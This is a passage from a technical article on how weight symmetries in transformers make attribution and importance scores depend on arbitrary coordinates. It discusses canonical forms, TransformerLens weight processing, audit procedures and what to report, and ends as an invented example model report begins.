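| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| First rank direction | (3, −t) | (0, 0) |
| Second rank direction | (0, t) | (0, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |

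Deleting the second direction changes the adapter by a matrix of size 1 if t = 0 and about 100 if t = 100, although the two adapters were identical before the deletion. Kim proves that the size of this change can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of BA, which is 1 here. The only changes of basis that keep the same set of pieces are those that reorder and rescale the directions.

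Kim compared two copies of each of six trained adapters, three on DistilBERT and three on RoBERTa. The copies differed only by rescaling. For DistilBERT, a median of 42% of the 12 directions with the largest gradients in one copy were also in the other's top 12. For RoBERTa, the median was 33%. After each copy lost the quarter of its directions with the smallest gradients, the median accuracies of the two copies differed by only 0.34 percentage points for DistilBERT and not at all for RoBERTa. Balancing made the rankings agree, but it would not if the copies also differed by a change of basis that mixes directions.

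The score for a product matrix also works for an adapter, and can measure how sensitive the loss is to the adapter as a whole. To rank parts of an adapter, we first have to choose how to divide it, and the matrix BA doesn't determine that choice.

### Scores computed from weights alone

Some metrics score a layer from its weights without running the model on any data. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines a family of these metrics that other researchers have used to choose pruning rates, learning rates and layers for adapters. Most of them depend on the overall size of a matrix. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying one matrix by b and dividing the other by b can make these metrics as large or small as we like for either layer.

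The exception is α, an exponent that describes how the eigenvalues of WᵀW are distributed, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Scaling W multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, which leaves the shape of the distribution, and therefore α, unchanged. Supporters of the metric say that well-trained layers usually have an α between 2 and 6.

To test α, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks on MNIST and reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting one of three later hidden layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but often raised α far above 6. Replacing a layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to about chance, yet gave a similar spread of α values. In GPT-2, they found almost no correlation between a randomized layer's α and the model's performance.

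These resets, which Mason-Williams and colleagues call function-preserving, preserve the function only approximately. Even for the three layers that mattered least, the reset changed the predicted digit for 3% to 4% of test images. The resets are good evidence that α predicts performance poorly, but they don't show that α differs between two networks with exactly the same function.

Attention heads have an exact symmetry. We can replace a head's value matrix W_V with W_V B, for any invertible B, without changing the head's function if we also replace W_O with B⁻¹W_O. If W_V has full column rank, we can choose B to give W_V B any nonzero singular values, and therefore give its Gram matrix (W_V B)ᵀ(W_V B) any distribution of positive eigenvalues. So we can't infer anything about the head's function from the α of its value matrix unless we first fix the head's basis.

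A score that uses only weights can still be invariant if it is designed to account for the symmetries. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives a number ρ that measures how strongly a head can interact with rotary position embeddings. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly heads behave as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Bento also used ρ to choose half of the heads for YaRN, a method that adapts rotary embeddings to longer texts. This harmed the model's predictions less than applying YaRN to every head. These results support ρ as a guide to what kind of head each one is, rather than how important it is.

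### Moving credit between heads

Direct logit attribution does not change under any rescaling inside a head, because it uses the head's final output. But it does depend on where the model stores its biases, because a head's value bias adds a constant to the head's output, and we can move that constant into the layer's output bias.

Suppose two heads contribute 4 and 2 to a logit difference, and 3 of the first head's 4 comes from its value bias:

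| | Biases stored in the heads | Biases moved to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 1 |
| Head B | 2 | 2 |
| Layer's output bias | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The heads swap places although the model's behaviour has not changed. We could also give head B a new value bias and subtract the effect of that bias from the layer's output bias. This can give a head any score on a given prompt, provided its output matrix can affect that logit difference.

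TransformerLens moves all value biases into the layer's output bias when it loads a model, unless the user turns this off. According to its documentation, the layer's output is the same whichever head a bias belongs to. The scores for every head in GPT-2 may therefore be different when computed with other software. Subtracting each head's average output over a dataset also removes the dependence on where the biases are placed, because the bias is the same in the average as in any single output.

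Credit can be divided arbitrarily between two heads that have the same attention pattern. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that we can replace one head with two that keep its query–key product, one with α times its value–output product and the other with 1 − α times, where α is any number. If the original head scored 6, the new heads score 3 each with α = 0.5, or 18 and −12 with α = 3. Deleting one new head has a different effect from deleting the original, so even ablation scores depend on the split. This replacement needs a spare head, and Wang and Wang's list of attention symmetries omits it because their theorem assumes that inputs can vary each head's pattern separately.

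#### When one head erases another's output

Heads can also have large scores of opposite sign because the model has learned to use some heads to cancel the output of others. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager et al., 2023) reports this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer write roughly the opposite. Together, these six heads remove a median of about 91% of the vector.

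To check that the later heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input that the later heads use to compute their values. With this change, 91% of the first head's output remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

Direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing separately. The first head's score for the difference between the model's top two predictions correlated at −0.70 with the erasing heads' scores. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

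Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which the first head appears to matter, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first head has a large score in favour of "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced its input with unrelated text, its score stayed about the same, so the score can't reflect any information from the prompt. In the same test, four other high-scoring heads lost most of their scores.

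A value bias could make a score the same on every input, but it probably isn't the cause here, because Janiak and colleagues used TransformerLens, which by default removes such biases from the heads.

Erasure is part of how this model works and does not come from a choice between equivalent sets of weights. Other components can read the first head's output before the third layer removes it, so we can't delete the writing and the erasing together. The amount of erasure also varies from prompt to prompt. Choosing a canonical form would therefore leave both scores in place. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking scores by patching activations. They studied only one head in one small model, so we don't know how common the problem is.

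### Are the attention weights themselves unique?

Researchers had earlier debated a similar question about the proportions of attention that a head gives to each token, which many had read as explanations. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different sets of proportions can give exactly the same output on the same input when the number of tokens exceeds the width of the head's value vectors by at least two.

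Suppose each value is a single number, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The attention proportions (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give a weighted average of 1, and so do (0.5, 0, 0.5). The middle token gets half of the attention in the first case and none in the second. BERT's heads have a width of 64, so many different attention patterns can give the same output for a text of a few hundred tokens.

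Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. In the example, both patterns become (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1 but no longer adds up to 1. When the team applied the method to BERT, a well-known peak of attention to the marker between sentences disappeared in the middle layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that gives unique weights that are still proportions.

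*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the 2019 proof ignores how the proportions are computed. A head computes its pattern from queries and keys through softmax, which limits the patterns it can produce. Whether the pattern is unique therefore also depends on the dimension of the key vectors.

This kind of non-uniqueness is weaker than a symmetry. The alternative pattern gives the same output on one input, but there may be no weight change that produces such patterns on every input while preserving the model's function. Under the conditions of Wang and Wang's theorem, no such change exists, because equivalent networks must have the same attention proportions, up to the order of the heads. Even then, a large proportion doesn't show that a token had a large effect on the output.

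## Which version of the network should be used to compute scores?

If a score differs between equivalent versions of a network, a researcher has four options. They can use only quantities that are the same throughout the orbit, keep the downloaded version's coordinates and publish a map to any other version, convert the network to a canonical form, or report the score's range or average over the orbit.

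### Using only invariant quantities

Many useful scores are already invariant, including the contribution of a whole head to a logit difference. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes going further and building transformers from "relational quantities". It replaces the token vectors with the dot products between them, which don't change when we rotate the residual stream. The attention between two tokens would be a learned function of the dot product and lengths of their vectors. Inside a head, the model would learn the product W_V W_O instead of learning the two matrices separately.

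Working with products takes more memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's W_V and W_O together hold about 1 million numbers, but their product holds 16.8 million. Most matrices of that size couldn't come from a head, because the product's rank can't exceed the head's width of 128. François and Ravera suggest enforcing this limit by storing the product as two thin matrices. This brings back the freedom to change basis, but only in how the product is stored.

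Dot products between token vectors also don't capture how the model's weights act on those vectors. The final residual stream vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same length, but an unembedding column of (1, 0) gives them logits of 2 and 0. An invariant description must also include the vectors' dot products with the unembedding and other weights that read from the residual stream.

François and Ravera report no experiments, and their relational attention is a new architecture, so it can't score an existing model. The general approach of using only invariants doesn't work for questions about parts that the network's function doesn't determine, such as one coordinate of a value vector.

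### Keeping the coordinates and publishing a map

This option takes little work if someone records every change of coordinates when it happens, but recovering a lost map is much harder. Sweeney relabelled the residual coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the start of several fine-tuning runs, then tried to match coordinates between runs after 1,500 steps. The recorded maps were still correct for every coordinate. Matching the final models by their activations recovered an average of 60.3% of the coordinates, and chaining matches between checkpoints saved every two steps recovered 91.1%.

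Errors in such a chain carry forward. In the worst run on a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, two bad matches each misplaced more than 1,900 of the 2,048 coordinates, and only 0.29% of the coordinates were correct at the end of the chain.

A map lets other people reproduce a score in their own copy of the model, but it gives them no reason to think the published coordinates were worth scoring.

### Averaging over the orbit

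An average over the orbit is invariant, but it can lose the information we wanted. If we average activation times gradient over all rotations of the stream, every coordinate gets the same score, the total divided by the number of coordinates. In the earlier example with scores of 6 and 0, both coordinates average 3 and range from −0.16 to 6.16, so neither the average nor the range can rank them.

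Rescaling causes a different problem, because the scale factor has no upper limit. A neutral weighting would treat every tenfold range of factors alike, giving 1 to 10 the same weight as 10 to 100, and so on. There are infinitely many such ranges, so equal weights can't add up to one. We have to choose some other weighting, and the average depends on it. In the toy network at x = 1, the gradient for w is 6/w:

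| Weighting over the orbit | Average gradient for w |
|---|---|
| w between 1 and 10, all values equally likely | 1.54 |
| w between 1 and 10, equal weight per factor of ten | 2.35 |
| w between 0.1 and 10, equal weight per factor of ten | 12.90 |

This gradient ranges from zero to infinity, so its range doesn't help either. But one end of a range is sometimes informative. When we rescale the query and key matrices of the two heads in the previous section, their joint gradient scores have no maximum, but their minimums are 2 and about 4.24. Those minimums are the same for every rescaled copy, so they can rank the heads. Estimating an average or range also usually requires computing the score on many copies of the model.

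### What makes a good canonical form?

A canonical form must preserve the output that the score explains. Centring the unembedding is therefore acceptable for explaining probabilities, but not for explaining raw logits, which it changes. Fine-tuning a model to remove its LayerNorm isn't canonicalization, because it produces a different function.

The rule must also give the same result for every network in the orbit. Balancing a head's matrices gives the same result for copies that differ only in scale, but not for those that differ by a general change of basis, so we have to say which symmetry a form is canonical for. One simple check is to apply the rule twice, since the second pass should change nothing.

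The rule should also be numerically stable, because one that magnifies rounding error won't give reproducible scores. Finally, the form should suit the claim the score supports. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a common way to choose a basis, can have problems meeting all of these conditions except the first.

#### What singular value decomposition leaves free

SVD writes a matrix M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns of V. Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values, usually in descending order. If M is the product W_V W_O, we can store UΣ as the value matrix and Vᵀ as the output matrix. Every copy of the head has the same M, so this choice appears to fix the basis.

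However, flipping the sign of any column of U together with the matching column of V leaves M unchanged. A head of width 64 with distinct nonzero singular values therefore has 2⁶⁴ equally valid singular value decompositions. Each flip reverses the sign of one coordinate of the value vector, which changes that coordinate's activation but not its activation times gradient.

Equal singular values allow more choices of axes. If M is a 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then M = R(2I)Rᵀ for any rotation R, so any pair of perpendicular axes is valid. The choice of axes changes the scores of the value coordinates, just as rotating the residual stream changed the scores of its coordinates.

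Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near-ties make the result unstable. Compare these two matrices:

| | Top row | Bottom row | Singular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1) | Along the axes |
| Second matrix | (1, 0.001) | (0.001, 1) | At 45 degrees to the axes |

No entry differs by more than 0.001, yet the singular directions are 45 degrees apart.

We can fix the signs with a convention, such as making the entry with the largest absolute value in each column of U positive. But if two entries of opposite sign are almost equally large, rounding can determine which sign the column gets. The convention also depends on the axes of the residual stream, because rotating the stream can change which entry is largest.

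François and Ravera acknowledge both kinds of remaining freedom. They also choose axes for the residual stream by applying SVD to the matrix of token activations. Those axes depend on the text, and a prompt of 100 tokens spans at most 100 of a model's 4,096 dimensions, which leaves the axes in the other 3,996 undetermined. To publish scores for such coordinates, we would need a fixed reference text whose activations span the whole space.

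Even a unique decomposition doesn't determine how to divide the singular values, Σ, between the value and output matrices. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* puts all of Σ in the value matrix, which makes the value vector as long as the head's output. François and Ravera put the square root of Σ in each matrix. For a direction with a singular value of 4, the value coordinate is twice as large in the first version as in the second, and its gradient is half as large. The first version suits a claim about the size of the head's output, but neither gradient size is more correct.

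### What does TransformerLens do?

TransformerLens, a widely used software library for studying the internals of language models, has several options that move a model towards a canonical form. Its defaults changed in April 2026. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the weights as published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The older loader, HookedTransformer, still processes weights by default, which includes moving value biases out of the heads as described in the previous section.

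With the new loader, users have to request this processing by calling a function named enable_compatibility_mode. It turns on four of the five options below and leaves the last one off:

| Option | Freedom it removes | Freedom it leaves | Scores it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | Moving gains and normalization biases into the next matrices | Rotating the stream | Sizes and gradients of gains and reading weights |
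| center_writing_weights | Adding multiples of **1** to what writers produce | Rotations that keep **1** fixed | Raw component outputs and their lengths |
| center_unembed | Shifting all logits together | The choice of logit target | Attributions for raw logits |
| fold_value_biases | Moving value biases between heads and the layer | Changes of basis inside heads | The split between heads and the layer's bias |
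| refactor_factored_attn_matrices | Most changes of basis inside heads | Signs, and rotations among equal singular values | Scores for queries, keys, values and their matrices |

#### Folding LayerNorm

This option absorbs the gain and bias into the next matrix. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the full processing for direct logit attribution, because code written for absorbed gains gives wrong answers on raw weights. Suppose a component's normalized contribution is (1, 3), the final gains are 2 and 1, and the unembedding column is (1, 1). The component adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 to the logit, but multiplying its contribution by the raw column gives 4. The 4 is simply an error, and code that applies the gains itself also gets 5 from the raw weights.

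For LayerNorm models, the same option also centres the columns of the reading weights. The project's derivation, *further comments*, does this after absorbing the gains. Centring first can change the result. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, the normalized stream is (1, −1), and a reading column is (3, 1). The correct result is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Absorbing the gains first turns the column into (6, 1), and centring then turns it into (2.5, −2.5), which still gives 5. Centring first turns the column into (1, −1), and absorbing the gains then turns it into (2, −1), which gives 3.

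In an RMSNorm model, only the gains should be folded, so the instructions for TransformerLens are to turn off both bias folding and the centring of reading weights when using its folding function.

#### Centring the writing weights

Centring the writing weights preserves the function of a LayerNorm model, but it would change the function of an RMSNorm model. RMSNorm turns the stream (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). If we centre the stream first, it becomes (1, −1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged.

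Setting an option to "True" doesn't guarantee that the step runs, because the software can override the setting. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the older loader logs a warning and skips gain folding and writing-weight centring for OLMo 2, which normalizes after each block. It also skips gain folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Comparing log-probabilities before and after processing is a simple way to check that the steps that ran were valid for the model.

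#### Centring the unembedding

This option works with either kind of normalization and makes raw-logit attributions the same as those for the centred logit.

Subtracting the same number from every logit can change the probabilities in models that cap their logits before softmax. Suppose a model replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30). Logits of 30 and 0 become about 22.8 and 0. If we first subtract 15 from both, they become about 13.9 and −13.9, so the gap grows from 22.8 to 27.7 and the probabilities change. The older loader turns this option off for such models.

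#### Folding the value biases

This option changes nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no value biases.

In a LayerNorm model, the result depends on whether we also fold LayerNorm. The earlier head contributes 4 to a logit difference, 3 of it from its value bias. Suppose another 0.5 comes from the LayerNorm bias passing through W_V and W_O. Folding only the value biases leaves the head with a score of 1. Folding LayerNorm first makes the 0.5 part of the value bias, so the head's score becomes 0.5. Folding value biases alone therefore gives different scores for two equivalent copies of the network that store the same constant in different places.

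#### Refactoring the attention matrices

This experimental option applies SVD to each head's value–output and query–key products. TransformerLens splits the singular values equally between queries and keys because there is no obvious reason for either to be larger. It handles the query and key biases by adding an input that always equals 1 and treating each bias as one more row of its weight matrix.

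The query–key step isn't valid for models with rotary embeddings, because they apply a position-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices. Grouped-query attention is also an obstacle, because query heads that share a key matrix would generally need different bases for that matrix.

#### How much freedom remains?

The default processing removes only a small part of the freedom in a modern model. In Llama-3.1-8B, absorbing the gains and centring the unembedding remove about 270,000 free parameters by the counts given earlier, or about 2% of the continuous freedom. The remaining 13.1 million include 8.4 million from rotating the residual stream and 4.2 million from value–output changes of basis.

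The remaining changes don't affect direct logit attribution scores for whole components. But no single stream coordinate or value coordinate has special status in the same model. Unequal gains would have prevented most rotations, so absorbing the gains even removes something that distinguished the original axes.

Processing also has practical drawbacks. Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, so recovering the originals requires reloading the model. The older loader warns against processing in low-precision formats. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* also advises against it for mixture-of-experts models, because a small numerical error can send a token to a different expert and greatly change the logits.

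### Do the original coordinates contain useful information?

Canonicalization can discard information about how a model learned. In the toy network, gradient descent with very small steps never changes w² − v², because both squares change by the same amount. If training ended at w = 2 and v = 3, the difference is −5, so it was also −5 at the start. The equivalent copy with w = 20 and v = 0.3 has a difference of about 400, so the same training couldn't have produced both from one starting point. Converting either copy to the canonical form w = v sets the difference to zero, which removes this information about the starting point.

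François and Ravera see such conserved quantities as a reason to remove the redundant directions from training. Their method keeps only the part of each update perpendicular to the orbit. They acknowledge that "perpendicular" depends on how we measure distance between weight settings and that no choice of distance is canonical, so even a method designed to avoid arbitrary coordinates needs a convention.

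The stored coordinates can also reveal a model's ancestry. Sweeney matched the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with those of three possible relatives. All of the model's coordinates matched the same-numbered coordinates in its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for a sibling of that parent and 0.2% for a model from an earlier generation.

This shared numbering is useful for merging models. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks and averaged their weights. The merged model classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. When Sweeney relabelled one copy's coordinates before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%, although the relabelling didn't change what that copy computed. Choosing new axes separately for each model could destroy the same correspondence, especially with a method as sensitive as SVD can be.

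These results are good reasons to keep the original weights when studying training or comparing related models, but weaker reasons to rank importance in the original coordinates. The value of w² − v² describes where training started, and matching numbers show that models share an ancestor. Neither shows that a coordinate has a distinct role in the computation, and the preference for particular axes that researchers have measured in trained models is small. Invariant scores are the better default for claims about what a model computes. A canonical form is useful when the part in question has no invariant score, but the choice of form then needs justification.

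### Can the function alone match two models' coordinates?

Sweeney proves in Proposition 6.1 that no rule can match coordinates between models with no common ancestor using only what the models compute.

Let A(θ₁, θ₂) be a rule that takes two models' weights and returns the coordinate change that lines up the second model with the first. If the rule uses only the models' functions, then relabelling the second model by a symmetry H can't affect its answer:

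A(θ₁, θ₂H) = A(θ₁, θ₂)

But a correct map has to undo the relabelling:

A(θ₁, θ₂H) = H⁻¹A(θ₁, θ₂)

Both equations can hold only if H⁻¹A(θ₁, θ₂) = A(θ₁, θ₂), meaning H changes nothing. So no such rule can exist for a model with a real symmetry. For example, suppose unit 1 in one network corresponds to unit 1 in another. Swapping units 1 and 2 in the second network doesn't change its function, so a rule based on the function still matches unit 1 with unit 1, even though the correct match is now unit 2.

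Under the proposition, we can still compare invariant scores, or match models by their weights, activations or ancestry. Converting each model to a canonical form also gives a map between them, because the conversion uses the weights. However, if the models compute different functions, that map may only pair the direction with the third-largest singular value in one model with its counterpart in the other, and the two directions could have unrelated roles.

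Aligning two networks by their activations doesn't guarantee a good match either. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately, and tested them on new text. The best map that paired coordinates one to one, allowing sign flips, predicted activations less accurately than each coordinate's average did. A rotation explained 14.6% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 46.7%.

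## How should a score's dependence on coordinates be tested and reported?

To find out how much a score depends on the chosen version of a network, a researcher can make other versions with exactly the same function and compute the score again. Kim developed this idea into an audit for gradient scores, and Sweeney uses a similar one for claims about individual coordinates. The same steps work for other attribution scores:

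1. Write down the claim and the symmetry it should respect. For example, "this head matters most to the model's predictions" should survive any rescaling inside the heads.
2. Prove on paper that the planned weight changes preserve the function, then use them to make several copies of the network. Keep a record of each change.
3. Check that every copy gives the same outputs as the original.
4. Compute the scores on each copy with the same inputs and settings.
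5. If the scores are equivariant, use the recorded change to map them back to the original coordinates.
6. Compare the scores, their ranking and any decision based on them.
7. Repeat the comparison on the same copies with the proposed remedy, such as an invariant score or a canonical form.

The audit is informative only if the symmetry could change the score. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the size of any head's weight gradients, so a gradient ranking would pass an audit that used only rotations, even though rescaling inside the heads can rank them in any order. If a component has no exact symmetry, Kim advises reporting that and stopping.

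Without step 5, an audit can report a false disagreement, as when Sweeney's relabelled models appeared to have entirely different top-ten coordinates. The map should come from the record, because matching the copies by their activations can introduce new errors.

### Measuring the change

Kim's audit report contains four main measures. To illustrate them, suppose five heads score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the original network, and 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3 in a copy:

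| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit difference | The largest absolute change in any logit on any test input | Should be close to zero |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed | 0.5 |
| Top-k overlap | The share of the original's k highest-scoring heads that are also in the copy's top k | 100% for k = 2, 67% for k = 3 |
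| Change in decision | A comparison suited to the decision, such as which heads to remove | The lowest-scoring head is the fifth in the original and the third in the copy |

The top two heads are the same in both versions, but the least important head is different, which would change the choice of which head to remove. Researchers should therefore compute the overlap at the k their claim depends on.

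Kim compares rankings by top-k overlap and sets of removed heads by the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the ELECTRA example, the two sets of 22 heads shared 18, so their overlap is 18/22, or 82%, but their Jaccard index is 18/26, or 69%.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee the same decisions. One form of privacy-preserving training clips (shortens) the gradient of any training example whose length exceeds a threshold. Kim tested this on DistilBERT, using the original copy's median gradient length as the threshold. Under the strongest rescaling, the rank correlation between gradient lengths in the original and rescaled copies averaged 0.998, yet 19% of clipping decisions changed because the median length grew about 3.5 times, which pushed many examples over the threshold. Kim therefore also reports the ratio of the mean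 scores.

The threshold has to stay fixed for this comparison. Karasan chose each threshold on the original model and did not adjust it for the rotated copies. Choosing a new threshold for each copy would instead test whether users who tune the method separately reach the same decisions.

### Checking the outputs

If the two copies' outputs differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because the copies compute different functions and their scores may correctly differ. Kim treats such a result as a sign of a broken transformation, not as evidence against the score.

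The check should compare the output that the claim is about. For shifts of the unembedding, it should compare probabilities or logit differences instead of raw logits. Kim also keeps the attention mask fixed and turns off dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training.

Low precision can hide mistakes. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so it rounds a logit of 20.05 to 20. A forgotten bias that changed the logit by 0.05 could go unnoticed. In the same range, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.000002 apart. Rounding can also swap the ranking of two heads with nearly equal scores, which could be mistaken for coordinate dependence.

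For rescaling symmetries, we can avoid most rounding error by scaling only by powers of two, such as 0.5, 2 and 4. Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, unless the result is too large or too small to store. The rescaled network's outputs should normally match the original's to the last digit, so even a small difference is a reason to look for a mistake.

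Researchers have no agreed tolerance for other cases. Kim's code accepts logit changes of up to 0.01, while Sweeney uses a threshold of about 0.0001. The largest change in Kim's audits of GPT-2-medium was 0.00645, which is within Kim's tolerance but exceeds Sweeney's, although no top prediction changed. Repeating such a check in float64 would show whether the difference comes from rounding. Including a change that should fail, such as Sweeney's independent sign flips in GPT-2, also helps confirm that the check can detect an error.

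### Choosing the transformations

Kim recommends testing three ranges of scale factors. The table gives average results for DistilBERT, from 324 tests of head rankings and 216 tests of clipping:

| Scale factors | Overlap of the top three heads | Clipping decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 78.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 to 4 | 60.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.125 to 10 | 51.2% | 19.0% |

If only results from the widest range are reported, readers may object that the scaling is artificial. Reporting only the narrowest range understates how much the score can change. If a decision is the same in all three ranges, Kim accepts it as evidence about the function under the tested symmetry. If the decision changes only in the widest range, the score may still be usable if the scaling convention is stated. If it changes in the narrowest range, Kim recommends using an invariant score or converting the network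 to a canonical form before computing the score.

Kim justifies this last rule by arguing that ordinary checkpoints already vary in scale enough to change the conclusion. That doesn't follow, because balancing those checkpoints takes much smaller changes than the narrowest range allows. A more realistic test would compare the untouched checkpoint with its balanced copy. Other realistic tests could use the weight processing that an interpretability library applies or the rescaling that a compression method performs before pruning.

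It is better to construct worst cases than to sample copies at random, because a random sample could easily miss them. Kim's proof, for example, shows how to calculate scale factors that reverse a gradient ranking. If five randomly drawn copies all pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such copies that fail still extends up to 45%. With 20 copies, the limit falls to 14%. A proof that the score is invariant covers every copy, so the audit then mainly checks the code.

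The way a researcher draws random copies can also affect the result. In Karasan's 7,500 comparisons, rotation lowered the number of selected components 5,025 times and raised it 1,238 times. Karasan drew the rotations for most models from a family that tends to spread variance evenly across coordinates, and warns that other rotations might not produce the same downward shift.

### Separating coordinate dependence from noise

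Many attribution methods involve randomness, such as noise added to inputs or a random sample of examples. Their scores can differ between two runs on the same network, so a difference between two copies is not enough to show coordinate dependence. Rerunning the method on the original network with a new random seed shows how much of the difference could be noise.

Across Karasan's 12 combinations of model and question set, rotation changed a median of 29% of classifications, while the seed control changed none. The control used only one new seed for each combination. Using several would show how much the results normally vary.

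Using the same random seed for both copies doesn't always remove the effect of noise from the comparison. Suppose a method adds random noise to hidden activations, and the seed produces (1, 0). If we rotate the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees but add the same (1, 0), the noise points in a different direction relative to the network's computation. The score can therefore differ between the copies even if its average over many noise samples is invariant.

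Another useful check is to average over more random samples, which should reduce noise but not coordinate dependence. When Karasan increased the number of shuffles from 50 to 200 in four test cases, the median share of passages whose component count changed under rotation fell only from 87% to 86.5%.

A deterministic score on a fixed set of inputs needs no seed control, but it may still depend on which inputs the researcher chose. Kim repeated the DistilBERT tests on different random subsets of the data to check that the disagreement was not specific to one subset.

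### What can a score that passes still get wrong?

A score that gives every head the value 1 passes any of these audits, and so does a score that ranks the heads in exactly the wrong order in every copy. To find out whether a score reflects what the heads do, researchers have to intervene on them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and propose several tests of this kind:

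- Agreement: do the scores correlate with the measured effects of changing the components?
- Necessity: does removing the components damage the behaviour more than removing the same number of random ones?
- Sufficiency: how much of the behaviour remains if only these components work normally?
- Specificity: what share of the components' total effect, across the target behaviour and some control behaviours, falls on the target?

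For example, suppose removing a head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on questions about capital cities and by 30 points on each of two unrelated tasks. Its specificity, the share of the total loss that falls on the capital-city questions, is 30/90, or 33%. If the unrelated tasks each lost 5 points instead, its specificity would be 30/40, or 75%. A coordinate audit can't distinguish these cases, because each head would behave the same way in every copy of its network.

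Barez and colleagues also propose stability tests that vary random seeds, method settings and prompt wording. It would be useful to test function-preserving copies of the network as well, because a gradient ranking could pass all of those tests and still depend on how the checkpoint's weights happen to be scaled.

A score that fails the audit can still be useful. Someone who prunes a model using raw gradients and then measures the pruned model's accuracy knows how well it works, even if the ranking depended on the coordinates. The failure undermines only the claim that the ranking describes the function the network computes.

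### What to report

Barez and colleagues write that research on internal mechanisms lacks standardized evaluation and established reporting practices. Kim's checklist covers audits of gradient scores, but there is no published standard for reporting the conventions behind attribution scores in general. The following list is therefore a synthesis of the problems that researchers have documented:

| What to state | Why |
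|---|---|
| Model and exact checkpoint | The files behind a model's name can change. Kim's code doesn't fix the model versions, so it records a digital fingerprint of the downloaded files. |
| Weight processing and software version | Libraries process weights differently, and TransformerLens changed its defaults in 2026. |
| Output target | A raw logit, a logit difference and a log-probability can each rank a different component first. |
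| Treatment of normalization divisors | Freezing a divisor and differentiating through it give different scores for the same weights. |
| Basis | Scores for single coordinates depend on the axes, and scores for directions depend on how the researcher picked the directions. |
| Scaling of features or factors | Rescaling an autoencoder feature or a pair of matrices can change its activation or gradient without changing its effect. |
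| Baseline | Integrated gradients and deletion both measure a difference from a reference, such as a black image or an average activation. |
| Symmetries tested | Readers need the type and range of changes, the number of copies, the numerical precision and the largest output error to judge what the score survived. |
| Results under at least one other convention | Several conventions can be invariant and still disagree. |

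The last item lets researchers report only the convention that gives the most attractive result. Barez and colleagues list such selective reporting among the field's problems. Karasan records the planned analyses in one file and later additions in others, which is a good safeguard because readers can tell them apart.

### A model report

ExampleLM is an invented model, and all numbers in the following report are illustrative. The model has 144 heads and applies LayerNorm before each block.

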